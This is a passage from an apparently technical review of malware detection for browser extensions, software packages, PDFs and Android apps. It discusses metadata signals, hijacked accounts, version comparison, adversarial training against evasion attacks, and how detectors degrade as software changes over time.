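If a detector records a missing average rating as zero, a decision tree can learn to treat zero as a separate case, but a linear model that associates higher ratings with safety will score an unrated extension as riskier than one with a single star. A separate yes/no feature for whether any ratings exist would avoid this.

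Sparse metadata can also have an innocent explanation that isn't available to a detector. ConfuGuard flagged a package with no introductory documentation and a name very similar to another package's. It belonged to one of the security company's customers, who used it to link other packages and complained that the alarm damaged their reputation. The company responded with a list of exempt publishers, which solves the problem only for publishers it already knows. Zhang and colleagues note that a detector also can't easily identify suspicious maintainers without prior information about them.

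### Records that change hands

A long record shows what an account or project has done, but not who controls it now. Pantelaios and colleagues describe three ways a trusted extension can turn malicious. An attacker may break into the developer's account, buy the account from a developer who has lost interest, or pay the developer to insert code. In each case the extension keeps its age, ratings and users, and the browser installs the new version automatically.

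In 2018, attackers took over the Chrome developer account of the file-sharing service Mega and released an update that stole the keys to users' cryptocurrency wallets. No threshold for account age or popularity would have stopped the update, because Mega's record was genuine.

The same could happen to Otter Log. After its first month, it scores 4 points on the three-feature detector, all for sending addresses to a server. Suppose its developer sells it four years later, and the buyer releases an update that sends users' browsing histories to a different server without asking them. The description is unchanged, the code still sends addresses and the account is old, so the score is still 4, below the 7 that would flag it.

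Stores can make accounts harder to steal. npm's *Threats and Mitigations* calls stolen passwords the most common attack and recommends two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. npm has been making it compulsory in stages, starting with the maintainers of its 100 most important packages. Two-factor authentication does not stop an owner from willingly selling an account.

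A change of publisher name might reveal a sale, but the evidence suggests it is a weak signal of malware. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) studied 209,167 Chrome extensions available at some point between June 2022 and March 2025. The publisher's name changed for 20.0% of those that Google had labelled as malware and 11.0% of the rest. Malware is so rare, however, that only 235 of the 23,033 extensions with a changed name were malicious. That is about 1%, roughly double the rate for all extensions, but if a rule flagged every name change, about 99% of its flags would be wrong. The publisher's name can also change without the extension changing owner.

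Even the store's own records can be inconsistent. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had returned to the Chrome store at some point despite a removal for malware. One extension disappeared and returned several times between November 2022 and July 2024, then disappeared again with no published reason. In March 2025 the store changed the reason to malware, although the extension had not been updated in the meantime. A detector that used past removals as a feature would have changed its assessment of identical code, and a researcher who took labels from the store would have labelled the extension differently before and after March 2025.

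### Comparing versions

A detector can avoid being misled by an inherited record if it examines what an update changed. If zₖ is the current version and zₖ₋₁ the one before, the difference in their features is

Δ = φ(zₖ) − φ(zₖ₋₁).

Comparing the two versions cancels out anything they share, including the good ratings the new owner inherited. Otter Log's honest version also sent addresses, so that behavior cancels out too. The remaining differences are a new server address and a missing request for consent, which the detector can pick up only if it has features for them. The comparison also leaves much less code to examine.

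Pantelaios and colleagues built a system on this idea, using 922,684 extension versions. They first looked for extensions whose ratings had suddenly turned from good to bad, since users who notice a malicious update may leave a warning. Because the system uses the change in ratings instead of their level, a high average from before the update doesn't hide the problem. The researchers then searched the comments for words associated with malware and checked whether the complaints followed an update, which narrowed the list to 45 malicious extensions.

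They then identified which browser functions each extension's malicious update had started to use, and searched the rest of the store for updates that made similar changes. The search led to 143 malicious extensions in 21 groups. Of these extensions, 64 were still in the store, with about 2.5 million users. The method can find malware that neither users nor Google had flagged, but it needs some victims to complain first, and only 2,256 extensions had the 50 or more rated comments that the first stage required.

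Comparison can also work across stores. Chaudhry and colleagues took extensions that Google had removed from the Chrome store for malware and compared their code with versions of the same extensions in Microsoft's Edge store. They confirmed 13 malicious extensions on Edge with about 150,000 users. These had remained there for an average of 480 days after Google removed the Chrome version.

One was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days, it copied users' Facebook cookies, the small files that keep them logged in, to an outside server. Google removed it from Chrome in August 2024, but it stayed on Edge for more than a year, where its listing showed a clean record, and it received two updates shortly after the removal.

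The comparison itself was difficult because the two stores' versions had often gone through minification separately, which gave identical code different names and formatting. A text-based method found some similarity in only 196 of 586 pairs of versions. The researchers therefore also compared syntax trees with the names removed, using the score

similarity = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ − d) / (s₁ + s₂ + d),

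where s₁ and s₂ are the numbers of nodes in the two trees and d is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Two trees of 1,000 nodes that differ by 40 edits score 96, just above the researchers' threshold of 95. Calculating d exactly took about ten days for 190 pairs, so a large store could not do this for every update.

Matching extensions across stores also depends on metadata that publishers can change. The researchers relied on a service that links extensions with similar names, publishers and descriptions. Publisher names differed between the two stores by an average of 16.8 single-character edits for Chrome malware and 13.0 for other extensions. Some malicious pairs probably differed too much for the service to link them, so the true number on Edge may be higher than the 13 found.

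A detector can compare a package's published files with the project's public source code. Li, Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that relied on malicious code often being absent from the public repository. This comparison suits hijacked projects, where the attacker may control the release but not the repository. Zhou and colleagues found malicious packages whose own source code was public, and the comparison would not expose these.

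Comparing versions works best when the earlier version was harmless, as in hijacked projects and some package confusion attacks. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 package confusion attacks on npm and found that in 13% of them, the attacker added the malicious code at least five days after the first release. Most of the other packages were malicious on the first day, as Heron Tab was, so they had no harmless version to compare with.

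## Does training against simulated attacks protect a detector?

Training data usually contain little malware disguised to evade the detector being trained. In adversarial training, the developer adds such examples by simulating an attacker, collecting the altered malware that the detector misses, and retraining the detector on it. The simulation can change the numbers that the classifier receives, which is fast, or the files themselves, which is slow but realistic. Researchers disagree about whether the fast method also protects against real attacks.

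### Impossible values and misleading distances

A program's feature values all come from the same program, so many of them depend on each other. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give an example from network traffic. In real traffic, the number of bytes sent always equals the number of connections times the number of bytes per connection. Suppose a computer sends 6,000 bytes over 20 connections, or 300 bytes per connection. A feature-space attack might lower the bytes per connection to 200 and leave the other two values alone, but 20 × 200 is 4,000, so no traffic could have those three values.

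A feature vector can satisfy every known equation and still match no working malware. The feature extractor φ discards information, so an attacker can't simply run it backwards to get a program. Many feature-space attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) point out that this direction tends to lead away from the vectors that valid programs produce, and that making the resulting vector valid again often undoes part of the attack.

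The usual measure of distance causes a separate problem. In the PDF study by Tong and colleagues, the simulated attacker looks for a vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²,

where f(x) is the classifier's score, x_M is the original malware's vector and λ sets the penalty for changing it. With yes/no features, the sum is just the number of features that changed. Removing the script tag, which breaks a malicious PDF, adds only 1 to the sum, while inserting pages from an ordinary document can switch on up to 1,195 features in the data that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, used. The penalty therefore steers the simulated attacker towards the change that ruins the malware.

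### The training loop

Tong and colleagues train their detectors in a loop:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Alter malicious training examples to lower their scores. If the attack changes real files, run each one in a sandbox to check that it still does harm.
3. Add the altered examples to the training data, labelled as malicious.
4. Retrain the classifier and return to step 2, stopping after a fixed number of rounds or when the attack finds nothing new.

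One round of training against simulated attacks is rarely enough, because the retrained classifier has weaknesses of its own. With the largest PDF detector, the attack still found many new evasions in the early rounds. It began to fail noticeably after the sixth round and found no new evasions after the tenth.

In mathematical form, the aim is to choose the classifier's parameters θ to achieve

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ Δ(x)} L(g_θ(x′), y) ],

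where L is the penalty for a wrong answer, y is the correct label and Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the simulated attacker can produce. The inner maximum is the worst such version, and E averages over the training data. Most of the disagreements in this field are about what Δ(x) should contain.

Adversarial training can't add information that the features lack. The rewritten Heron Tab has the same feature values as the benign Otter Log, so even if the store adds it to the training data as malware, the retrained three-feature detector must flag both apps or neither. If it flags both, Otter Log becomes a false positive, so adversarial training can raise the false-positive rate even when every simulated attack is realistic.

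Realistic attacks are also slow to simulate. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 45 seconds to produce one altered Windows program, but only 0.002 seconds to produce one altered feature vector. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues worked with reports of what each program did in a sandbox, and estimated that altering and rerunning real programs throughout training would take about seven years on their equipment. Training a detector requires only the feature values that a working altered program would have, so they edited the reports instead, allowing only changes that a real program could cause. This took 45 hours.

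### The PDF experiment

Tong and colleagues compared both kinds of training on four PDF detectors. Two, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, record which structural paths lead to the objects in a file. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses metadata (such as file size, author name and creation date) and the positions and counts of keywords in the content. One version keeps the numerical values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

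The main realizable attack inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF, and uses a sandbox to check that the file is still malicious. The researchers ran it on 100 malicious PDFs held out of training, and the table gives the share that were still detected. Conserved features are those an attacker can't change individually without breaking the attack. In one version of feature-space training, the simulated attacker could not alter them. A dash means the researchers did not define conserved features for that detector, because its features are not yes/no values.

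| Detector | Features | No adversarial training | Feature-space training | Feature-space, conserved features fixed | Training on the realizable attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961 | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 135 | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes/no | 135 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Feature-space training was enough for PDFRate but left a large gap in robustness for the two structural detectors, SL2013 and Hidost. Preventing the simulated attacker from changing the conserved features, which malware needs to work, closed most of that gap for SL2013 and all of it for Hidost. Presumably the unrestricted attacker had been producing files without those features, so the classifier learned to catch files that real attackers would not send.

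The choice of features to fix also matters. When the researchers fixed only features involving JavaScript, which an expert might pick by hand, SL2013 withstood every attack, but Hidost withstood only 53% of them, fewer than with no features fixed.

The PDFRate result is weaker evidence for feature-space training than it looks. The version with yes/no features withstood every attack before any adversarial training, so only the version with numerical features shows an effect from training. Switching to yes/no features helped as much as retraining, perhaps because adding more of something already in the file no longer changes the feature. That fits the view of Gimenez and colleagues that developers should also address evasion in how they turn files into features. The experiment can't show whether PDFRate's metadata or its content made the difference, since every version used both.

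On ordinary files, feature-space training kept the AUC at about 99% or higher. But at false-positive rates below about 1%, the range that matters most, Hidost and the numerical PDFRate detected noticeably less malware than before. Holding the conserved features fixed removed much of this loss for the structural detectors.

### Protection against a different attack

Detectors trained on the realizable attack did well against it but poorly against others. Tong and colleagues tried five more attacks, including one that adds features typical of benign files and one that hides malicious code inside a benign PDF. Adding benign features got every file past most of the detectors trained on the realizable attack, and hiding code in a benign PDF also defeated most of them. Detectors trained in feature space with conserved features held fixed completely withstood the attack that adds benign features.

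Another attack, which exploited faulty feature extraction, had defeated the detector built only on conserved features. It reduced the robustness of the numerical PDFRate detector trained on the realizable attack to about 30%, but the one trained in feature space stayed at 100%. The yes/no detector trained with conserved features held fixed withstood 98% of these attacks even though they hid those features, so it had evidently learned to use other evidence as well.

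This seems to favour the less realistic method, but the comparison was uneven. To save time, Tong and colleagues generated the altered files for realizable training from only 40 malicious PDFs, so a lack of variety may explain part of its weakness. The attack that adds benign features also produced only feature vectors, but they counted it as realizable because someone could add the corresponding objects to a PDF.

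Other attempts at adversarial training have produced far more false positives. Chen and colleagues cite a PDF detector whose false-positive rate rose to as much as 85% and an Android detector whose rate rose to 67%. A detector can withstand almost any attack if it flags nearly everything, so robustness figures mean little without the false-positive rate. An Android detection contest described in *DeepTrust* (2025) excludes any entry that flags more than 1% of benign apps, and scores feature-space and realizable attacks on separate tracks.

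Chen and colleagues trained their own PDF detector using a mathematical bound on the worst case instead of searching for successful attacks. They measured distance by counting changed branches of the PDF's structure instead of single features. Inserting any number of pages changes one branch, so it counts as one change even if it switches on 1,195 features. Across three types of insertion and deletion, they proved that an average of 92.27% of malicious test files would stay detected whatever the attacker did within the limits. The false-positive rate was 0.56%, far below 85% but more than five times the rate of under 0.1% that ordinary PDF classifiers have reached.

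Attackers could still evade this detector by going beyond the limits, but they had to make more changes to the PDF. One automated attack needed up to 21 times as many changes as it needed against the comparison detectors. An attack adapted to the new defence needed 3.7 times as many.

### When impossible examples help

Dyrmishi and colleagues investigated why feature-space training works in some cases and not others. They trained detectors with a standard attack from image research, which ignores all constraints between features, and then tested the detectors against realistic attacks.

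Training against simulated attacks helped a detector of traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The share of realistic attacks that the detector withstood rose from 0%, 71% and 85% on the three datasets to 100% on all of them, even though none of the simulated attacks satisfied the known constraints on real traffic.

On Windows malware, the same method did almost nothing.

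| Windows detector trained on | Altered malware still detected |
|---|---|
| Original data only | 76.25% |
| Feature changes without constraints | 76.83% |
| Feature changes that satisfy the known constraints | 75.75% |
| Working, altered programs | 95.24% |

Raising the number of feature-space examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Training examples can therefore be useful even if they are impossible, and satisfying the known constraints isn't enough to make them useful.

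The researchers found that direction and distance mattered more. If δ is the change that an unrealistic attack makes to a feature vector and δ′ the change that a realistic one makes, the similarity of their directions is

cos(δ, δ′) = (δ · δ′) / (|δ| |δ′|),

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 on the botnet data, where both attacks changed the same feature most: the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. On Windows malware the similarity was only 0.39.

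The Windows attacks also differed greatly in how far they moved a program's features. On average, the realistic attack moved them 42 times the distance between a malicious program and the nearest benign one, while the unconstrained attack moved them 0.02 times that distance. Assuming small changes is sensible for images, but here it left the training data without most of the region that altered Windows programs can reach. Tong and colleagues did not make these measurements, so it is unclear whether the same explanation fits the PDF results.

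### Changes the defender didn't anticipate

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that developers should train detectors on every change that attackers can make in practice and no others. They applied this to a type of classifier that a commercial antivirus product uses to read sandbox reports. Their simulated attacker could add actions to a report and change the names of files and other items. It could not replace the system functions that a program called, or remove actions, since removing them might require rewriting the malware. Almost every altered report got past the classifier before adversarial training, and almost none did after several rounds of it.

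Their result qualifies the earlier finding that behaviour is hard to disguise. Obfuscation barely affected a detector that counted system calls, but sandbox reports also contain details such as file names, which an attacker can change without reducing the harm the program does. The training protects only against the changes on the researchers' list, and their malware came from just three families. They also warn that training against one attack can make a classifier more vulnerable to others.

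Training examples need variety even when the list of possible changes is complete. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (*REPLICANT*, 2026) trained seven Android detectors against two simulated attackers. Both attackers disguised malware by adding code from the same stock of benign fragments, but one chose the addition that helped most at each step, while the other tried more varied sequences. The table shows the average share of malware that each attacker got past the detectors after training.

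| Detectors trained against | Success of the step-by-step attacker | Success of the varied attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The step-by-step attacker | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| The varied attacker | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Training against the varied attacker gave better protection, even from the other attacker, but it lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%.

That protection mostly disappeared when attackers had code fragments that weren't used in training. In another test, the researchers trained the detectors using half of the fragments. The varied attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half and 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them.

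A monotone detector would avoid this weakness, even if the defender had never seen the added code. The monotone restriction lowered F1 by 7 to 24 points in the Google Play tests described earlier, compared with about 6 points for adversarial training here, though the two studies used different data.

### Python packages

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training for a detector of malicious Python packages, both in the laboratory and on new uploads to PyPI. Their detector counts files, lines of code, calls to 215 sensitive functions, suspicious sequences of behaviour and signs of obfuscation. The researchers simulated attacks by altering only source code, changing how it represents text, how it names and calls functions, and how much useless material it contains.

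The simulated attacks did not alter a package's age, publisher or download count, and the detector does not use any of these. The "metadata" in the detector's feature list comes from the package's installation script, which is code. The experiment therefore tests only program-content features, not forged or purchased registry history.

The table shows the laboratory results with a false-positive rate of 1%.

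| Detector | Unaltered malware detected | Altered malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| With adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

Montaruli and colleagues report a 2.5-fold increase in robustness after retraining a detector on altered packages. The detection rate rose by about 2.5 times its original value, to about 3.6 times the original. The researchers generated the test packages separately, against the retrained detector, but used the same types of alteration as in the training packages, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle a new type.

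The benefit was much smaller on real uploads. Over 80 days, the researchers scanned 122,398 package releases, of which 354 were known to be malicious. With adversarial training, the detector found 65 obfuscated malicious packages instead of 59, an increase of about 10%, but 181 unobfuscated ones instead of 183. Each version raised 1,210 false alarms, so more than 80% of its alarms were wrong. Only 26% of the malicious packages that either version found used the types of obfuscation simulated in training, which limited how much the training could help.

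Even this small gain depended on how much altered data the researchers used. They tried adding between 10% and 100% of their altered packages, in steps of ten percentage points. Only with 20% did the detector find more malware than it did without adversarial training. When they added all the altered packages, the number found fell from 242 to 146.

The overall gain from 242 to 246 could easily be luck, because the researchers chose the 20% setting using the same 80 days of uploads. A later collection of 216 malicious packages, uploaded over 37 days, is better evidence. Adversarial training raised the number found from 147 to 153, and from 167 to 180 when the researchers also trained both versions on the earlier uploads. The earlier uploads helped more than the altered packages did, adding 20 detections without adversarial training and 27 with it.

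### Detectors that retrain as malware changes

Many detectors retrain regularly to deal with concept drift. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) added adversarial training to one such Windows detector. The detector converts each program into an image and updates its classifier every month, using older labelled programs and 500 recent ones.

One attack changed the brightness of the image's pixels without producing a program. The other altered real programs by adding detours and do-nothing instructions, without changing what the programs do. The table gives results averaged over five monthly updates. Attack success is the share of detected malware that the attack then got past the detector. The pixel column shows the stronger of two versions of the pixel attack.

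| Training | Pixel attack succeeded | Program attack succeeded | Unaltered malware detected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
| Small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Large pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| Altered recent programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| Altered recent and older programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

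Training on pixel changes protected the detector from pixel attacks if the training changes were large enough. Training on small changes reduced the success of equally small attacks to 3.2%, but left the detector exposed to larger ones. Neither version reliably protected against altered programs. The fall from 12.9% to 10.2% is small compared with the variation between months (a standard deviation of about 7 to 9 percentage points).

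Training on altered programs gave the opposite result. It more than halved the success of the program attack but did nothing against pixel changes. That trade-off is acceptable for a defender worried about real malware, because the attacker has to deliver a program and can't edit the image the detector makes from it.

The researchers set each detector's threshold for false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2% and averaged the results, so worse performance on unaltered files appears as missed malware. Training on altered recent programs barely reduced detection of unaltered malware. Adding altered older programs reduced it from 70.0% to 31.3% and improved protection by less than two percentage points. Much of the loss may have occurred because altered malware replaced the originals in the training data, whereas the usual training loop keeps both.

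The program attack was unusually weak even without a defence. Li and colleagues suggest that the detector's image processing smooths out small, local changes. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a detector that reads a program's bytes directly. The comparison included only malware that all nine versions of the detector had recognised before the attack, which left as few as 54 files in one test. These were probably the easiest files to recognise, so the attack might succeed more often on other malware.

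Training on both kinds of attack may help. *Q-MALDetect* (2026) tested this on another image-based malware detector and found that it worked better than the other defences in the study. An attack that applied several methods in sequence still succeeded 34% of the time.

Monthly retraining can also erase protection that a detector already has. McFadden and colleagues followed their Android detectors for three years, using attackers that learned only at the start. An attacker with full knowledge of the model succeeded 0.1% of the time against detectors that had adversarial training and no later updates. Ordinary monthly updates improved accuracy on new apps but raised attack success to 19.4%. When the updates included altered malware as well as new apps, attack success was only 0.6%, and accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary retraining. An attacker who kept learning during those three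 years might have done better.

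## Which features last longer as software and malware change?

Detectors need regular retraining even when nobody attacks them, because malware and legitimate software both keep changing. A feature lasts if the rule a classifier learned from it still works on software released later. To find out whether metadata or program content lasts longer, researchers have to train classifiers on older software and test them on newer software, which many studies don't do.

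### How a random split hides drift

A random split draws the training and test data from the same mixture of years, so the test measures how well a classifier recognises items similar to those it has already seen. An app store needs to know how well the classifier will judge next month's uploads. A time-ordered test estimates this by training the classifier only on items from before a cut-off date and testing it on later ones.

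Nearly identical copies widen the gap between the two tests. Suppose Heron Tab's publisher uploads five such extensions in one week. In a random 80:20 split, each copy has a 20% chance of being in the test data. If one is, the chance that the other four are too is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the classifier has almost certainly trained on at least one of them. If the data is split by date instead, with the cut-off before that week, the classifier has trained on none of the five.

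The threshold must also be set on data that predates the test data. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) plan a Windows study that sets the threshold on data from just before the test period and then keeps it fixed. They cite an Android classifier, trained on a year of data, whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

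### The Chrome Web Store experiment

Rosenzweig and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same extensions. In November 2023 they downloaded the store's contents, and they used Chrome-Stats, a service that archives listings and code, to obtain extensions that Google had removed as malware. After discarding extensions without a valid manifest or the scripts they wanted to analyse, they had 7,140 malicious extensions and 63,598 that they treated as benign because these were still in the store and had last changed before 2023. Malicious extensions take about a year to be caught on average, so most of the 63,598 were probably benign, though a few may not have been.

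The researchers first trained their metadata, source-code and combined classifiers on a random 80% of this collection. Then they moved all the malware published or updated in 2023 from the training data to the test data and trained again.

| Classifier | Accuracy, random split | Malware missed, random split | Older malware missed, 2023 withheld | 2023 malware missed, 2023 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
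| Metadata | 97.9% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 54.1% (170 of 314) |
| Source code | 97.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 78.5% (216 of 275) |
| Combined | 98.4% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 66.2% (182 of 275) |

The three classifiers are nearly tied on the random split and flag 1.3% to 1.9% of benign extensions. Withholding the 2023 malware hardly affects their results on older malware, but each misses more than half of the new malware.

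The random split could hardly have shown this, because only 4.4% of the malicious extensions dated from 2023, while 73% dated from 2019 or 2020. Missing every malicious extension from 2023 would have lowered a classifier's overall detection rate by at most about 4.4 percentage points.

### Does the metadata lead survive?

The metadata classifier did best on the 2023 malware, but it was tested on 314 extensions and the other two classifiers on 275, because the parser failed on 39. Perhaps those 39 were easy for the metadata classifier and raised its score.

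The counts limit how much that could matter. Assume that the 275 extensions are a subset of the 314, as the design implies, and let m be the number of them that the metadata classifier missed. It missed 170 in total, of which at most 39 could be among the unparsed extensions, so

170 − 39 ≤ m ≤ 170.

The metadata classifier therefore missed between 131 and 170 of the 275 extensions, or 47.6% to 61.8%. Even the upper figure is below the 66.2% missed by the combined classifier and the 78.5% missed by the source-code classifier. The size of its lead is less certain. In the worst case, it missed 46 fewer extensions than the source-code classifier but only 12 fewer than the combined one, and that smaller difference could be due to chance.

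A more serious gap is that the test contains no benign extensions from 2023, so the metadata classifier may just have flagged more of everything. A set of 35,462 unlabelled extensions published or updated in 2023 provides some indirect evidence. The original classifiers, trained on the random split, flagged 10.7% of them using metadata, 8.8% of the parsable ones using source code and 9.9% using both. Those rates are close, so flagging more of everything probably doesn't explain metadata's large lead over source code, though it might explain part of the smaller lead over the combined classifier.

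Many of these flags were probably wrong. The researchers examined 200 of the 1,131 extensions that all three classifiers had flagged, and found 40 malicious and 12 suspicious ones. Google had already removed another 28 as malware. The 200 came from groups of extensions with similar code, so the 20% rate of malicious extensions may not hold for the rest.

A smaller test seems to reverse the ranking. By January 2024, Google had removed 60 of the unlabelled extensions as malware. The metadata classifier had missed 19 of the 60 (31.7%), while each of the other classifiers had missed 7 of the 41 that the parser could read (17.1%).

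The same check weakens this result much more than the first one. The parser failed on 19 of the 60 extensions, and the metadata classifier's 19 misses could include all of those extensions or none of them. Its miss rate on the 41 extensions that both classifiers could process was therefore between 0% and 46%, a range too wide to rank the classifiers. The comparison also depends on what a store does with extensions its parser can't read. If the store let them all through, the source-code classifier would in effect have missed 26 of the 60, compared with 19 for the metadata classifier.

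All three classifiers did better on these 60 extensions than on the withheld 2023 malware. One likely reason is that their training data included some malware from 2023.

### Metadata from after the decision

Rosenzweig and colleagues put the extensions in time order, but some of the feature values are from later dates. They collected the metadata after downloading the extensions in November 2023. If Otter Log's last update was in March 2021, the dataset would record the users and ratings it had more than two years later, which a store judging that update in 2021 could not have known.

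The benign extensions had more time to build up a record than the malicious ones, as did the benign npm packages used to test MeMPtec. User counts, ratings and words in reviews could all reflect this difference. The number of extensions by the same developer could too, since the developer may have released some of them later.

This would inflate the metadata and combined classifiers' results but not the source-code classifier's. The problem may be small, because the most important metadata features were the file count, the file size and words in the listing, which a store has on the day of upload. But the researchers don't report results without the later information, so the miss rate for a store judging new uploads is probably somewhat higher than 54.1%.

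### Why the Chrome detectors got worse

To measure the decline year by year, the researchers trained the combined classifier on all earlier extensions and tested it on that year's, for each year from 2019 to 2022. The table shows their results with the threshold fixed at 8.8%. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Test year | Malicious extensions | Malware detected | Benign extensions flagged | Alarms that were correct |
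|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,061 | 82.0% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| 2020 | 2,139 | 81.3% | 0.15% | 99% |
| 2021 | 465 | 55.7% | 3.5% | 39% |
| 2022 | 402 | 52.5% | 3.7% | 29% |

One of the study's tables lists 1,465 malicious extensions for 2021, but only 465 fits its other results.

The last column exaggerates the decline, because malware fell from 32% of the tested extensions in 2019 to 2.8% in 2022. If the share of malware had stayed at 32%, 87% of the alarms would still have been correct at the 2022 error rates. But the detection and false-positive rates don't depend on the share of malware, and both became much worse.

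In 2019, more than 90% of the malware was in the store's photo and search-tool categories. The classifier detected most of the malware in those two categories, but almost none of the hundred or so malicious extensions in others. By 2022, most malware was in other kinds of extension, and only about 11% was in the photo and search-tool categories.

Detection improved within some categories. In productivity, the largest category, it rose from 0% in 2019 to 27%, 39% and then 48%. In the "fun" category it reached 83%. Much of the overall fall therefore seems to come from the disappearance of large, repetitive batches that were easy to catch. That doesn't explain all of it, because detection in the accessibility category fell from 69% in 2020 to 34% in 2022. The published category counts don't quite add up to the yearly totals.

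Benign extensions changed as well. The classifier flagged none of the 70 benign photo extensions in 2020 but 27% of the 109 in 2021, perhaps because they resembled the malicious wallpaper extensions in its training data.

Newer products can widen the gap between training and test data. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) studies extensions based on generative AI, which would have been rare or absent in training data from before 2023.

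In 2021, extensions began to use Manifest V3, a new version of the manifest format that replaces background scripts with a service worker and restricts downloading outside resources. Honest developers who move to V3 change both the manifest and the code. The next table shows how much malware the combined classifier detected in each version.

| Format | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest V2 | 81.3% of 2,139 | 61.4% of 407 | 83.1% of 83 |
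| Manifest V3 | – | 15.5% of 58 | 44.5% of 319 |

V3 extensions account for little of the 2021 fall in detection. Without the 58 malicious V3 extensions, the detection rate that year would have been 61.4% instead of 55.7%, still far below the 2020 rate of 81.3%. In 2022, however, V3 extensions made up 177 of the 191 misses.

The classifier may have learned to treat V3 as a sign that an extension is benign, because almost all the malware in its training data used V2. Its error rate on benign extensions in 2022 is consistent with this, since it flagged 2.9% of those using V3 and 5.7% of those using V2. But the kind of malware changed along with the format. The store stopped accepting new V2 extensions in January 2022, so any new kind of malware would mostly have arrived in V3, and these figures can't separate the effects of the two changes.

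Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest that the source-code classifier missed the most 2023 malware because attackers were hiding harmful code while leaving traces in the metadata. This is a guess, because they didn't measure whether obfuscation had become more common, and the move to V3 and newer JavaScript would also change the syntax features even if attackers weren't hiding anything.

### Which features stayed important

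The researchers also ranked the combined classifier's features after each yearly retraining. File count ranked first every time, although its importance score fell from 0.027 in 2019 to 0.021 in 2023. Archive size was in the top five from 2021 onwards. Words from the listing moved in and out of the top five. "Wallpaper" ranked fourth in 2020 and second in the next two years, but dropped out in 2023. One permission, which lets an extension see the user's most visited sites, ranked second in 2020 but did not return to the top five. Two source-code features were in the top five in 2019, but none were in later years.

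This suggests that crude file attributes lasted longer than particular words or permissions, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The ranking measures which features the classifier used on its training data, not which ones worked the following year. Each training set also included all the earlier ones, so the large batches from 2019 and 2020 kept influencing the ranking long after they had become rare in the store. And a family of 2,457 syntax features can matter a lot together even if no single feature ranks highly.

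### Android: permissions, calls and behaviour

Android researchers have longer records. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, which had too few. It includes three groups of features for every app. The static features are Drebin's mixture of manifest and code features, and the dynamic features come from sandbox reports. The third group describes the app's call graph, a map of which functions call which others.

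They trained classifiers on the 2013 apps and never updated them. The table gives the AUC of one type, gradient-boosted trees, in later years.

| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static (manifest and code) | 98.4% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Dynamic | 94.0% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| Call graph | 98.1% | 81.5% | 76.4% |

Static features lasted best in this comparison, while call-graph features started out nearly equal and then fell behind. The result varies with the model, though. A linear classifier had a higher AUC in 2018–2025 with call-graph features (83.0%) than with static ones (79.8%). F1 scores fell much further than AUC, dropping from 91.6% in 2014 to 35.7% in 2018–2025 for static features. Part of that drop is because malware became rarer in the data, going from 40% of the apps in 2013 to just over 1% in 2024 and 2025.

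The dynamic features may have become less useful over time because the classifier relied heavily on file paths, domain names and other text in the sandbox reports. This text can change while a program's behaviour stays the same.

Kamol and colleagues also measured how far each feature's values had moved, whether or not the movement harmed detection. For each feature they computed

D = max over x of |F₂₀₁₃(x) − Fₜ(x)|,

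where F(x) is the share of apps with a value of at most x in 2013 or in year t. For a yes/no feature, D is simply the change in the share of apps that have it. The average for call-graph features reached 0.14 in 2025, the highest of the three groups. A feature that is rare in both years can't have a large D, so groups with many rare features will look steadier on this measure.

Benign apps had changed more than malicious ones on a related measure, especially in their call graphs. The researchers think updates to Android and its programming libraries are the likely reason. A detector can therefore become less accurate because legitimate developers have modernised their apps.

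*McNdroid* can't show whether manifest features outlast code features, because its static group contains both. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of more than a million apps from the same years, also uses Drebin-style features.

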